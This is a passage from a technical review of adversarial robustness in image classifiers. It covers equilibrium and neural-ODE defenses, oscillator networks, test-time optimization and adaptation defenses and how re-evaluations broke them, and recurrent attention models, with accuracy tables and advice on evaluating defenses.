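Stronger attacks could lower these figures. Both ways of estimating intermediate gradients are approximations, and with only eight solver steps, an attacker could unroll them all and differentiate the average directly. The PGD attack also ran for only ten steps. When AutoAttack replaced PGD, the accuracy of the network trained with unrolling fell from 42.67% to 37.27% at its final state and from 29.38% to 25.41% at its early state.

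Yang and colleagues compared their averaging defense with adversarially trained static networks of the same size. The larger static network, WRN-34-10, is a wide residual network with 34 layers.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Large DEQ | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WRN-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
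| Extra-large DEQ | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Yang and colleagues call the DEQs competitive, and the extra-large one is nearly two points ahead under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack was weaker than ten steps of PGD on both DEQs, while on the static networks it was stronger by more than four points. They explain that AutoAttack overfits to the estimated gradients, which don't match the states the defense uses. If each network is judged by its lower accuracy under the two attacks, the static ones lead by 1.4 and 0.5 points. They are also more accurate on clean images.

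The averaging defense accounts for much of the DEQs' performance under attack. When the label was predicted from the final state alone, their accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.27% and 43.97%, 8 to 11 points below the static networks. The robustness these models had in 2023 came from adversarial training, and larger static networks have since reached 74 to 75% with it.

### A neural ODE with stable equilibria

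Unlike a DEQ, a neural ODE can shrink the perturbation as it runs, because the image only sets the starting state. If v pulls neighboring states together at rate κ, the gap between two of them after time T is at most e^(−κT) times the original gap. With κ = 1 and T = 5, less than 1% of the gap remains.

The pull can't extend over the whole space, though, because with a single attractor every image would end at the same state and get the same label. A useful network needs several attractors. Each has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it, and the decision boundary follows the borders between basins. Integrating for longer moves each state deeper into its basin but doesn't move the borders, as with the purifier for a single number.

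In 2021 Kang and colleagues introduced SODEF, a neural ODE trained to have Lyapunov-stable equilibria, which means that a state starting close enough to an equilibrium stays close to it. They took a static classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, removed its last layer, and passed its features through the neural ODE and one or more ordinary layers. They reported that accuracy rose from 53.69% for the static classifier to 57.76% for SODEF at ε = 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% at an L2 bound of 0.5.

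Those gains were measured on AutoAttack images, many of which were unperturbed. When Croce and colleagues transferred stronger APGD perturbations from the static classifier, SODEF classified 52.2% of images correctly, compared with 53.9% for the static classifier under AutoAttack. Under the L2 bound, the figures were 58.2% and 59.1%. The ODE layer doubled the time needed to classify an image and made the classifier slightly less robust.

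This attack never used the ODE's own gradient, so a direct attack might push the 52.2% lower. Perturbations that crossed the static classifier's boundary nearly always crossed into another basin too, which suggests that the ODE had learned basin borders close to that boundary. Lyapunov stability guarantees that a small enough disturbance does no lasting harm, but it does not specify how small, so an attack can still succeed if a basin border lies within ε.

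A direct attack would need some care, because the solver can mask the gradients. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive-step solvers with a loose error tolerance did this in adversarially trained neural ODEs.

### More iterations than in training

A weight-tied network uses the same weights at every step, so it can run for more steps at test time than in training. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) tried this on Sudoku in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, with a network trained to run 16 steps. On puzzles with fewer given digits than those in training, accuracy rose from 17% to 52% when the network ran 128 steps. A similar network with ordinary self-attention gained less, from 14% to 34%, and its accuracy on the easier puzzles fell from 99.3% to 95.7%.

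The digits given in a hard puzzle are correct, so a longer search can find the right answer. But an attacker's perturbation supplies wrong evidence at every step, and running the network longer brings it closer to the equilibrium for the perturbed image. Miyato and colleagues did not test whether extra steps help under attack.

### Oscillators in place of ordinary units

The same paper did test robustness, with surprising results. Its networks, called AKOrN, replace ordinary units with oscillators based on the Kuramoto model, a physical model of synchronization. In the original model each oscillator has an angle θ, and

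$$\dot\theta_i = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

where ω is the oscillator's natural frequency. A positive coupling J pulls two angles together, and a negative one pushes them apart. AKOrN represents each oscillator as a vector xᵢ of length 1 in N dimensions and updates it by

$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big[x_i + \gamma\Big(\Omega_i x_i + \mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\big(c_i + \textstyle\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\big)\Big)\Big]$$

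The vector cᵢ carries input from the image or the previous block, and the matrix Ωᵢ makes the oscillator rotate by itself. Proj removes the part of the input that points along xᵢ, leaving the part that turns xᵢ, and Π rescales the updated vector to length 1. The convolutional network for CIFAR-10 has three blocks of three updates each. After each block, a readout measures how the oscillators are oriented relative to one another and passes the result on.

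Symmetric couplings, together with a few further conditions, guarantee that the updates lower an energy. Miyato and colleagues got better results without this restriction. The energy in their networks still fell fairly steadily, but nothing guarantees that the trained networks settle. They used no adversarial training. To test robustness, they attacked the oscillator networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, averaging gradients with EoT because the oscillators can start in random states.

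| Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional oscillators, N = 2 | 88.91% | 58.91% |
| Convolution and attention, N = 2 | 91.23% | 51.56% |
| Convolution and attention, N = 4 | 93.51% | 0.00% |
| Repeated ordinary convolution | 93.46% | 0.00% |

Repetition alone evidently does not cause the robustness, since the network that repeated an ordinary convolution had none. In a separate comparison, an oscillator network kept 64.9% accuracy with the projection and 0.1% without it. An ordinary residual network trained on noisy images reached at most 25.5%, with about the same clean accuracy as the network with the projection.

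The geometry of the update may explain why robustness vanishes with two extra dimensions or without the projection. When N = 2, the projection lets an oscillator move along only one line, so the input reduces to a single number a, and the oscillator turns by the angle arctan(a). If a = 100, it turns by 89.4°, and doubling a hardly changes the angle. The derivative at a = 100, 1/(1 + a²), is about 0.0001. If a falls to −100, the oscillator turns 89.4° the other way. A strongly driven oscillator therefore behaves much like a switch, with the same kind of shattered gradient as thermometer encoding.

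With N = 4, the update can point in any direction within a three-dimensional space, and this direction changes smoothly with the input even when the update is large. The same happens with N = 2 without the projection. Either change would therefore give the attacker a usable gradient, and each reduced accuracy under attack to almost nothing.

This explanation holds only if a is large in trained networks, which the paper does not report, though it would be easy to measure. The team's pictures show two-dimensional oscillators fluctuating from one step to the next, as they would with large turns. Habibi and colleagues instead propose that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that single features can't follow an adversarial gradient, while four dimensions allow a perturbation to get around the coupling. An attack could distinguish between the two explanations by using the real update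 in the forward pass and a gentler curve, such as arctan(a/50), in the backward pass. If the switches hide the gradient, accuracy should drop sharply under this attack.

The less flattering account has a precedent in spiking networks, whose units communicate by pulses. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) attributes the robustness of its neurons to gradients so steep that they become unstable and weaken the attack. Those neurons work differently from AKOrN's, but they show how an oscillation-inspired unit can make PGD fail without moving the decision boundary.

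### A second measurement in 2026

In September 2026 Habibi and colleagues retested AKOrN without adversarial training. Its accuracy was 64.98% under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, with 20 draws per gradient. When they pretrained the network without labels, to predict one altered view of an image from another, its accuracy under attack rose to 76.63%, averaged over five training runs. This was higher than that of the best static networks, and training took about 1/358 of the computation used for Bartoldson and colleagues' network. An ordinary ResNet-50 given the same pretraining had 0.17% accuracy under attack.

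The paper's own transfer test gives reason to doubt that figure. PGD perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the white-box result. At an L2 bound of 0.5, accuracy was 78.52% under the transferred attack and 82.11% under white-box PGD. A transferred attack that outperforms a white-box one is a standard sign of gradient masking. For AKOrN without pretraining, the white-box attack reduced accuracy by only two points more than the transferred attack (to 64.98% rather than 67.05%), compared with about 18 points more for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

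Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower their result, but they also offer evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily, from 79.80% with ten steps to 76.10% with 100, and accuracy under the black-box Square attack was 81.81%. The Square result is weak evidence, because random starting states change the scores from one query to the next and can misdirect the search. Boytsov and colleagues' randomized ensemble also did well against Square, even though its gradients were masked.

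Randomness is probably not the main source of the measured robustness, since a version with fixed starting states kept 76.81%. That version would be the natural one to attack next, because the evaluator could run Square or a decision-based attack on it without random variation in the scores.

Raising the number of updates per block from three to five, in both training and testing, lowered clean accuracy from 86.81% to 65.36% and accuracy under attack from 76.63% to 54.05%. With N = 4, accuracy under attack was 0.03%, which confirms Miyato and colleagues' finding. Two runs listed with identical settings had 75.85% and 30.13% accuracy under attack. Unless one entry is a misprint, the architecture alone does not determine whether a trained network resists the attack.

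The second measurement therefore confirms that AKOrN keeps substantial accuracy under AutoAttack, but neither team attacked the oscillators with a substitute gradient. The transfer result shows that the pretrained network's robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, below the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' static network.

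## Defenses that optimize the input or the model at test time

Equilibrium models and oscillator networks have to be trained with their loops in place. A defender who already has a trained classifier can instead add a loop that runs a few steps of optimization on each image, or on the classifier itself, before reading the label. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defenses of this kind in 2022. Seven optimize the image or the activations, and the other two are Kang and colleagues' neural ODE and Yoon and colleagues' ten-step purifier. None of the nine improved significantly on static models, and four made the underlying classifier less robust.

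### Nine defenses under one threat model

Croce and colleagues sort the defenses by what they change (the input or the model) and by their components. All nine use an iterative algorithm, and five of them use gradient descent. Seven need an auxiliary network, such as a generative model or a discriminator. Three make random choices, and one uses a collection of additional images.

Researchers had some reason to expect these designs to work. A static network has to resist every perturbation with the same parameters, whereas an adaptive defense can change almost anything after it receives the image. Test-time optimization had also improved accuracy on naturally corrupted images.

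The attacks in the study are white-box. If a defense processes images in batches, the attacker may control one image or the whole batch, depending on what the defense's designers allowed. The table gives the accuracy of the seven defenses on CIFAR-10. The bound is ε = 8/255 for all of them except closed-loop control, which both teams tested at 2/255.

| Defense | Inference time | Earlier figure | Re-evaluation | Static model alone |
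|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control (ε = 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive reversal | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Hedge defense | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Anti-adversaries | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Qian and colleagues | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |

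Four of these defenses used a static model that was already robust, and none raised its accuracy. The other three started from networks with little or no robustness and raised accuracy by 3.7 to 5.6 points.

The small losses in accuracy are weak evidence that the defenses do harm. The hedge defense's two-point loss, for example, is 20 of 1,000 test images. The losses are better evidence that the defenses do not help, because standard attacks measure a static model's accuracy fairly reliably, while a stronger adaptive attack could further lower the defended model's accuracy.

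### More confidence in the same answer

Anti-adversaries, which Alfarra and colleagues proposed in 2022, show most clearly how a defense can raise measured accuracy without moving the decision boundary. The classifier f first predicts a label ŷ. Two steps of gradient descent then change the image to make the classifier more confident in that label:

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x'),\,\hat y), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

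Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss. Attacks usually lower the classifier's confidence, and this step is meant to cancel that effect. But the classifier gives the new image the same label, ŷ, that it gave the input. If it calls a perturbed cat a dog with 52% confidence, the defense might return "dog" with 99%. The same perturbations therefore fool the classifier with and without the defense, so its true robust accuracy does not change. Numerical errors rarely flip a label, and this effect disappears with smaller steps.

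The apparent gain in robustness comes from the model's scores. The model is highly confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1, so the loss is zero and there is no gradient. This also hinders the Square attack, which relies on the scores.

Alfarra and colleagues obtained their 79.2% accuracy without testing perturbations transferred from the static model, although they acknowledged that such perturbations get around the defense. When Croce and colleagues transferred them, accuracy was 63.7% with or without the defense, lower than the 66.6% under the decision-based RayS attack. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried decision-based attacks and reported 86.0% accuracy with and without the defense. That is so close to the clean accuracy of 88.0% that they probably misapplied the attack or stopped it too early.

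Kulkarni and Weng (2024) later retested the defense in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, and their results fit the argument almost exactly. They ran nine attacks on three adversarially trained networks and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all nine. Adding anti-adversaries changed accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000.

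The hedge defense, which Wu, Pan and colleagues proposed in 2021, does not commit to a label. It takes 20 gradient steps from a random start to maximize the sum of the losses for all K labels:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x+\delta),\,k)$$

Its designers expected this to undo wrong predictions more often than right ones, because misclassified images have steeper gradients. But the objective itself does not favor the right label. With ten labels, the sum is 23.0 when all are equally likely and 41.5 when any one label has a probability of 91% and the others 1% each.

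The original tests mostly used perturbations made on the static model, and the designers' one adaptive attack ignored the random start. Croce and colleagues attacked a version with five hedge steps, using BPDA and averaging over four random starts, then tested the perturbations on the full 20-step defense. They also tested perturbations made on the static model, and counted an image as broken if either kind worked. Adding the defense to three static networks changed accuracy from 63.0% to 61.0% on the first, left it at 59.2% on the second, and changed it from 45.0% to 45.2% on the third. On the first network, accuracy under the transferred perturbations alone was 65.9%. It would have been 69.2% if the attack had followed the software's default of returning the clean image after a failure.

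### Attacks that ignored the optimization

Closed-loop control corrects activations instead of pixels. Its designers, Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), reasoned that a perturbation corrupts the activity more and more as it passes through the layers. They added an adjustable correction uᵢ to each layer's output:

$$h_{i+1} = f_i(h_i) + u_i, \qquad \min_{u}\; \sum_i \|h_i - R_i(h_i)\|^2$$

The function Rᵢ compresses each layer's activity to a few dimensions and reconstructs it, so the corrections move the layer toward the activity that clean images produce. This applies the manifold argument behind Defense-GAN to every layer instead of only to the input image.

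A perturbation can succeed without driving every correction to zero, and the attacker doesn't need the full gradient through the optimization. Once the defense has found its corrections, they are numbers added to the activations, so the attacker can hold them fixed and differentiate the last forward pass. The designers considered an adaptive attack infeasible because they thought it would have to drive every correction to zero and because the full gradient was too hard to compute.

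The designers had reported 50% accuracy at ε = 2/255, but only 11% at the usual 8/255. Croce and colleagues lacked some of the designers' settings when they reproduced the original 20-step PGD test, which attacked only the static network. They measured the 34.5% accuracy shown in the table. Accuracy fell to 9.5% when the same attack used gradients from the last pass, and to 5.6% under APGD.

AID-purifier (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) uses a discriminator trained to tell perturbed images from clean ones. It takes ten gradient steps to make the input look clean to the discriminator, then passes the result to the classifier. The designers tried an adaptive attack that combined the classifier's loss with the discriminator's output, but it was no stronger than their non-adaptive attack, which should have prompted them to look for a better adaptive attack.

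Croce and colleagues attacked the complete defense with BPDA. On CIFAR-100, perturbations transferred from the static model left 32.3% accuracy, but the direct attack left 18.2%, below the static model's 23.3%. The purifier appeared to help on photographs of house numbers at ε = 12/255, where a longer attack left 25.0% with the defense and AutoAttack left 10.5% without it. But the static model was unusually weak, since ordinary adversarial training produces a network with more than 40% accuracy on the same task.

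Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on images perturbed to fool a discriminator. At test time, their defense takes one gradient step to move each input toward images the discriminator classifies as clean. The static classifier was already vulnerable without this step. Its accuracy was 65.40% under a 100-step attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, but APGD with several losses reduced it to 7.7%.

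Perturbations made on this classifier had damaged the full defense less than perturbations made on a different network, which suggests that the classifier's own gradients were misleading. The test-time step is differentiable, so Croce and colleagues passed gradients through it and ran APGD from 100 starting points, which reduced accuracy to 12.6%.

### Steering the optimization toward a wrong label

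Self-supervised purification, from Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2020), optimizes the image for a task that needs no label. In the strongest version for CIFAR-10, the task is to give two altered copies of the image, a₁(x) and a₂(x), the same prediction:

$$L_{\mathrm{aux}}(x) = \|f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x))\|_2$$

The defense takes five steps to reduce this loss under each of 11 bounds, then keeps the result with the lowest loss. This requires 110 forward and backward passes per image. The loss measures only whether the predictions agree, so it can be low even when the model classifies both copies of a cat image as "dog".

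The published 51.02% came from a single-step attack on the static model. In the original tests, this attack was often stronger than PGD, which is a common sign of gradient masking. The 3.7% in the re-evaluation came from a thousand iterations of the attack that averages gradients over the images along the purification path.

Contrastive reversal (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) adjusts an image over 40 steps so that altered copies of it become more similar to each other and less similar to other images. In the released code, those other images came from the same test batch, so the attacker had perturbed them too. The published test used perturbations made on the static model. AutoAttack appeared weaker than simpler attacks (67.79% accuracy, against 63.83%) because it returned many images unchanged.

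An attack on the full defense, using BPDA and 16 random draws per gradient, lowered accuracy to 58.4%. Accuracy was 56.4% with a fixed random seed, so randomness contributed about two points. The re-evaluation used batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit on one graphics card. The smaller batches may have weakened the defense, but perturbations made on the static model gave nearly the same accuracy as in the original test.

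Croce and colleagues also ran a version with a separate, hidden set of comparison images to check whether controlling the whole batch gave the attacker an unfair advantage. In that version, the defense no longer improved on the static model, even against transferred perturbations. The apparent gain in the original test may therefore have depended on comparing each image with other perturbed images.

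### Models that adapt to a batch

Other defenses use the whole batch to update the classifier, an approach called transductive learning. *DENT*, the method in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021), makes the classifier's predictions more confident by minimizing their entropy. A second loss term keeps the classifier from giving every image in the batch the same label. DENT takes six update steps and changes only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalization layers.

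Attacking such a defense is awkward because the perturbed batch U determines the model that will classify it. If Γ(U) is the model after adaptation, the attacker has to solve

$$\max_{U}\; L(\Gamma(U),\,U)$$

A batch that fools one adapted model may produce a different model that classifies it correctly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, therefore looked for perturbations that fool many possible models at once:

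1. Attack the original model to obtain a perturbed batch.
2. Run the defense's adaptation on that batch and save the resulting model.
3. Find a batch that fools all the models saved so far, and return to step 2.
4. After a set number of rounds, submit the batch that did the most damage to the model adapted to it.

*DENT*'s designers reported gains of more than 20 points under AutoAttack. For one network with 58.0% accuracy when static, accuracy with *DENT* was 78.8% when AutoAttack was applied directly to the defense, but 59.3% under the strongest attack. Across seven networks, *DENT*'s effect under the strongest attack ranged from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 0.6. Simple PGD did nearly as well as the new method once Chen and colleagues selected perturbations that made the static model confidently wrong. Minimizing entropy tends to reinforce a confident error, which may explain why these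 perturbations survived the adaptation.

An attacker who can also choose the order in which images arrive does more damage. Chen and colleagues used this kind of attack to reduce *DENT*'s accuracy to between 2.5 and 7.7 points below that of the static networks.

Runtime masking and cleansing, a defense from 2020, retrains the model for each test image on the 1,024 most similar training images, including perturbed copies. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 93.1% on clean images and 97.6% under a PGD attack on the static model, so that attack made the defense more accurate. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 8.0%. With an adversarially trained network, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 39.6%, compared with 44.3% for the same network without the defense.

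One transductive method did keep a gain in accuracy under attack. After receiving the perturbed images, the defender adversarially trains a new network from scratch with fresh random choices. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.12% against perturbations designed to fool ten such networks, compared with 45.29% for a static network under AutoAttack.

The comparison is uneven because the attacker had the static network's weights but could only guess at the new network's. A static network with secret weights would have a similar advantage until somebody obtained them. The protection seems to come from hiding the final network, and the defense requires a complete adversarial training run for every batch.

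### Other people's images in the same batch

Batch adaptation also creates a risk that static models do not have. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can change the predicted label of an image without modifying it, by submitting other images in the same batch. They studied methods for adapting to natural corruption, most of which recompute normalization-layer statistics from the test batch.

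As an example with invented numbers, suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of 200 images. An image with the value 0.4 stays at 0.4 after normalization. If the attacker supplies ten of the images and gives each the value 10, the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4. The untouched image's value then becomes −0.04, and a unit that passes on only positive values outputs zero.

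On corrupted ImageNet photographs, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 made the model assign the attacker's chosen label to a targeted image in at least 92.8% of trials, across six adaptation methods. Corrupted CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack, and 40 malicious images succeeded in at least 82.9% of trials. The malicious images could contain anything in these tests. When Wu and colleagues limited the perturbations to 8/255 on ImageNet, 32 malicious images still succeeded in close to 100% of trials.

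An adversarially trained base model made the attack much less effective with eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Mixing in normalization statistics from training also helped. With a 60% weight on the training statistics and a robust model, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time with 20 malicious images.

These attacks assume that the attacker can see everyone else's images in the batch, which may be unrealistic for a public service. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) instead models a service that attackers and ordinary users query separately, and measures errors on the ordinary users' images. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) presents an attack on individual images that carry a trigger, and measures how easily a defender could notice it.

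### How to evaluate a test-time defense

Croce and colleagues found that the most effective attack differed from defense to defense, so they could not offer a standard test. They recommend the following steps:

- Transfer perturbations from the static model and other networks, including high-loss perturbations that failed to change the static model's label.
- Use Square and RayS to check that the defense is more robust than its static model.
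- Attack the full defense with APGD, using several losses and restarts.
- If gradients are missing or vanish, try several BPDA substitutes, including gradients from intermediate steps.
- Average over random choices, or fix the seed at each attack step.
- Design an attack for the particular defense, and check that it is stronger than the non-adaptive ones.

They still considered adaptive defenses promising and stressed that their results did not rule out the approach as a whole. They also asked researchers to weigh gains in robustness against added computation, and suggested that this computation might become an advantage if attacks required even more.

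*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) presents the long time needed to attack it as part of its defense. One adaptive attack took two days on eight graphics cards, compared with less than one day against DiffPure. But a longer loop slows every classification, and slowing an attack does not remove the perturbation.

### Defenses since the re-evaluation

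Among the later defenses, Kulkarni and Weng's follows the recommendations most closely. It runs the classifier twice. The first pass, on the image with a little random noise added, gives a provisional label. The second pass keeps only the units that matter most for that label, typically 50 of the 512 or 640 in the second-to-last layer. They based the defense on their observation that successful attacks shift activity from units important for the right class to units important for the wrong one.

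The evaluation used nine attacks, including six that transferred perturbations from the static model. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the defense improved accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 points but doubled inference time. The largest improvement was from 56.12% to 57.88%. With AutoAttack alone, the gains would have appeared to be as large as 4.1 points.

The improvement requires both the noise and the selection of units. Without the noise, accuracy under the nine attacks was 56.12%, the same as for the static model, because a perturbation that fools the first pass also selects the wrong units for the second. With the noise but without the selection, accuracy was 56.14%.

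Poor gradients may account for part of this gain of one to two points. The defense turns the first pass's scores into weights for the units, using a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 to make one label dominate. With two labels and a score difference of 1, the weaker one gets a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the gradient through the weights nearly vanishes. Kulkarni and Weng say that the soft weights let gradients flow between the two passes, but at this temperature that happens only when the scores are nearly tied. An attack with a higher temperature in the backward pass and many noise draws would test whether the gain is real.

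A fixed change to the network can achieve about as much. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, alter only the last layer, once, after training. They find the main directions in which the network's features vary across the training images and score direction uᵢ for class c by

$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c^{\top} u_i)^2$$

where λᵢ is the variance along the direction and β_c is the class's weight vector. They keep the highest-scoring directions for each class and remove the rest from the weights. The result is a static network that runs as fast as the original, so AutoAttack applies to it without modification. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy rose from 59.53% to 60.72%, or 61.02% with a tuned number of directions. Adding anti-adversaries or Kang and colleagues' neural ODE to the same network lowered it slightly.

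Singh and colleagues also built an adaptive version that chooses the directions from the test images. Under transferred L∞ perturbations, the fixed version was 0.5 to 1.5 points more accurate than the adaptive one for three of four adversarial training methods, and 0.8 points less accurate for the fourth. They ask whether a defense needs to adapt to individual test images, and in these results adaptation had no consistent benefit.

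Newer papers are more careful about what they claim. *ATAC* (2025) presents a defense for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, along with two attacks on that defense. One attack tries to trigger the defense's correction step while steering the whole system toward a wrong answer. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports protection against transferred PGD and AutoAttack perturbations. After testing an attack that averages over the defense's random views, the paper limits its claims to black-box transfer and calls defending against a fully adaptive attacker an open challenge.

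A proof of robustness would not depend on particular attacks. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) extends randomized smoothing to defenses that adapt in several steps, each of which receives only a noisy version of the image. The analysis accounts for the information that each step reveals about the image. The paper's defense uses an early step to decide which parts of the image to mask.

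On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 points over standard randomized smoothing. Adaptation let the team prove robustness for more images, and no later attack can reduce the certified accuracy. Because certified accuracy is a lower bound, true robust accuracy may not have risen by the same amount.

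## Extra inference steps on adversarially trained vision models

Croce and colleagues tested inference loops added to trained classifiers, and none raised the accuracy of a classifier that was already robust. A loop is more likely to help if adversarial training includes it, because training can then adjust every step to attacks on the whole system.

### A controller that queries the image

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues placed a recurrent controller on top of ResNet-152, a static network with 152 layers, and trained the two together on ImageNet. In this system, S3TA, the ResNet runs once per image. It produces a grid of 28 × 28 positions, each with a key k of 32 numbers and a value v of 2,016 numbers, plus a fixed code for the position. The controller then repeats

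$$q_t = Q(s_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \sum_p \mathrm{softmax}_p(q_t\cdot k_p)\,v_p, \qquad s_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(s_{t-1},\,a_t,\,q_t)$$

At each step, a small network turns the controller's state into four queries. How well a query matches the key at each position determines that position's weight, and the answer to the query is the weighted sum of the values. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, updates the state, and the last state determines the label.

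Answers to early queries can direct later queries to another part of the image. The starting state is the same for every image, so the first queries are too, and a two-step version can adjust its queries only once.

During training, Zoran and colleagues used PGD to push images toward a randomly chosen wrong label, with ε = 16/255. The gradient passed back through every attention step and the ResNet. They trained separate networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 attention steps, using 10 PGD steps per batch, and a second 16-step network using 30 PGD steps per batch. The 16-step loop was hard to train, so they first read the label from the fourth step, then the eighth, and later the last.

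### Accuracy by number of attention steps

The table gives accuracy under the same kind of targeted attack at test time. DENOISE is an earlier network with added layers that smooth its features. The last column covers 2,200 images, and the others cover the ImageNet test set.

| Network | PGD steps in training | Clean | 10 attack steps | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.66% | 53.48% | 36.91% | 29.5% | 27.64% |
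| S3TA, 2 steps | 10 | 72.30% | 55.08% | 40.13% | 33.97% | 32.63% |
| S3TA, 4 steps | 10 | 72.48% | 56.78% | 42.54% | 37.99% | 35.43% |
| S3TA, 8 steps | 10 | 72.14% | 56.02% | 42.63% | 38.48% | 35.44% |
| S3TA, 16 steps | 10 | 72.54% | 57.45% | 44.19% | 38.70% | 36.96% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.62% | 53.30% | 39.56% | 36.18% | 36.78% |
| DENOISE | 30 | 66.02% | 56.33% | 45.84% | 43.39% | 42.99% |
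| S3TA, 16 steps | 30 | 64.55% | 55.08% | 47.18% | 46.11% | 46.20% |

Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which more attention steps defend against longer attacks. The figures support this mainly for the first few steps. Against 1,000 attack steps, going from two attention steps to four added 4.0 points, but going from four to 16 added only 0.7. The 16-step network also gave the attacker's chosen label slightly more often than the four-step network (48.2% vs. 47.5%).

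S3TA kept its lead over static networks under stronger attacks. Zoran and colleagues replaced PGD's fixed steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each pixel. After 250 steps, accuracy was 36.83% for the best S3TA, 32.99% for DENOISE and 26.38% for the ResNet trained with 30 PGD steps. Each figure is about 10 to 11 points below the network's accuracy under 250 steps of PGD. Adam therefore found many perturbations that even 10,000 PGD steps had missed, but it was not especially effective against the recurrent network.

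On 1,000 images, the gradient-free attack SPSA left S3TA with 59.6% accuracy and the ResNet with 61.9%, only a few points below their clean accuracy. Zoran and colleagues acknowledge that differences between models under this attack are not very informative. They also plotted the loss around test images and found it smooth. These plots and the Adam results are better evidence against gradient masking than the SPSA results.

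Attacks with random targets are easier to defend against, since many of the targets are nothing like the object in the picture. Under an untargeted attack at ε = 16/255, the best S3TA model had 9.8% accuracy, compared with 6.3% for the ResNet. At 4/255 it had 46.75%, but a static network trained to keep its loss nearly linear around each image had 47.0%.

### Parameters and computation

Zoran and colleagues did not match S3TA and ResNet-152 for parameters or computation. Based on the layer sizes they published, the controller adds about 44 million parameters to the ResNet's 60 million. S3TA's version of the ResNet also needs about four times as much computation, because it keeps a 28 × 28 grid, whereas an ordinary ResNet-152 shrinks its grid to 14 × 14 and then 7 × 7 positions. Thirty-six of the 50 blocks therefore process four times as many positions, and the last three process 16 times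 as many.

Sixteen attention steps take less than 2% of the computation of the modified ResNet, so the two-step and 16-step networks, which have the same number of parameters, also use nearly the same computation. The 4.7-point difference between them is therefore the best evidence here that repeated queries help. The queries may not need to be sequential, though. Testing a two-step network with 32 queries per step would check this, since it would make as many queries in total as the 16-step network.

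S3TA's ten-point lead over ResNet-152 is harder to credit to iteration. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained the same static network against nearly the same attack and measured 39.2% accuracy under 2,000 PGD steps. Accuracy rose to 42.2% when they made the normalization layers behave the same way in training as in testing. A better-trained static baseline could therefore account for three to six points of the lead. They also found that adding layers kept raising accuracy under attack, up to 638 layers, but hardly improved accuracy on clean images. A deeper static network might close the rest of the gap.

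### Glimpses of the pixels

A glimpse model samples the image again at every step, whereas S3TA's controller reads one fixed set of features. *Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a glimpse model based on the retina. One part processes the whole image at low resolution and selects a point to focus on. Another takes 64 × 64 samples around that point, about 0.8 pixels apart at the center and 12 pixels apart at the edge of a 224-pixel image. A recurrent network combines the glimpses into a label.

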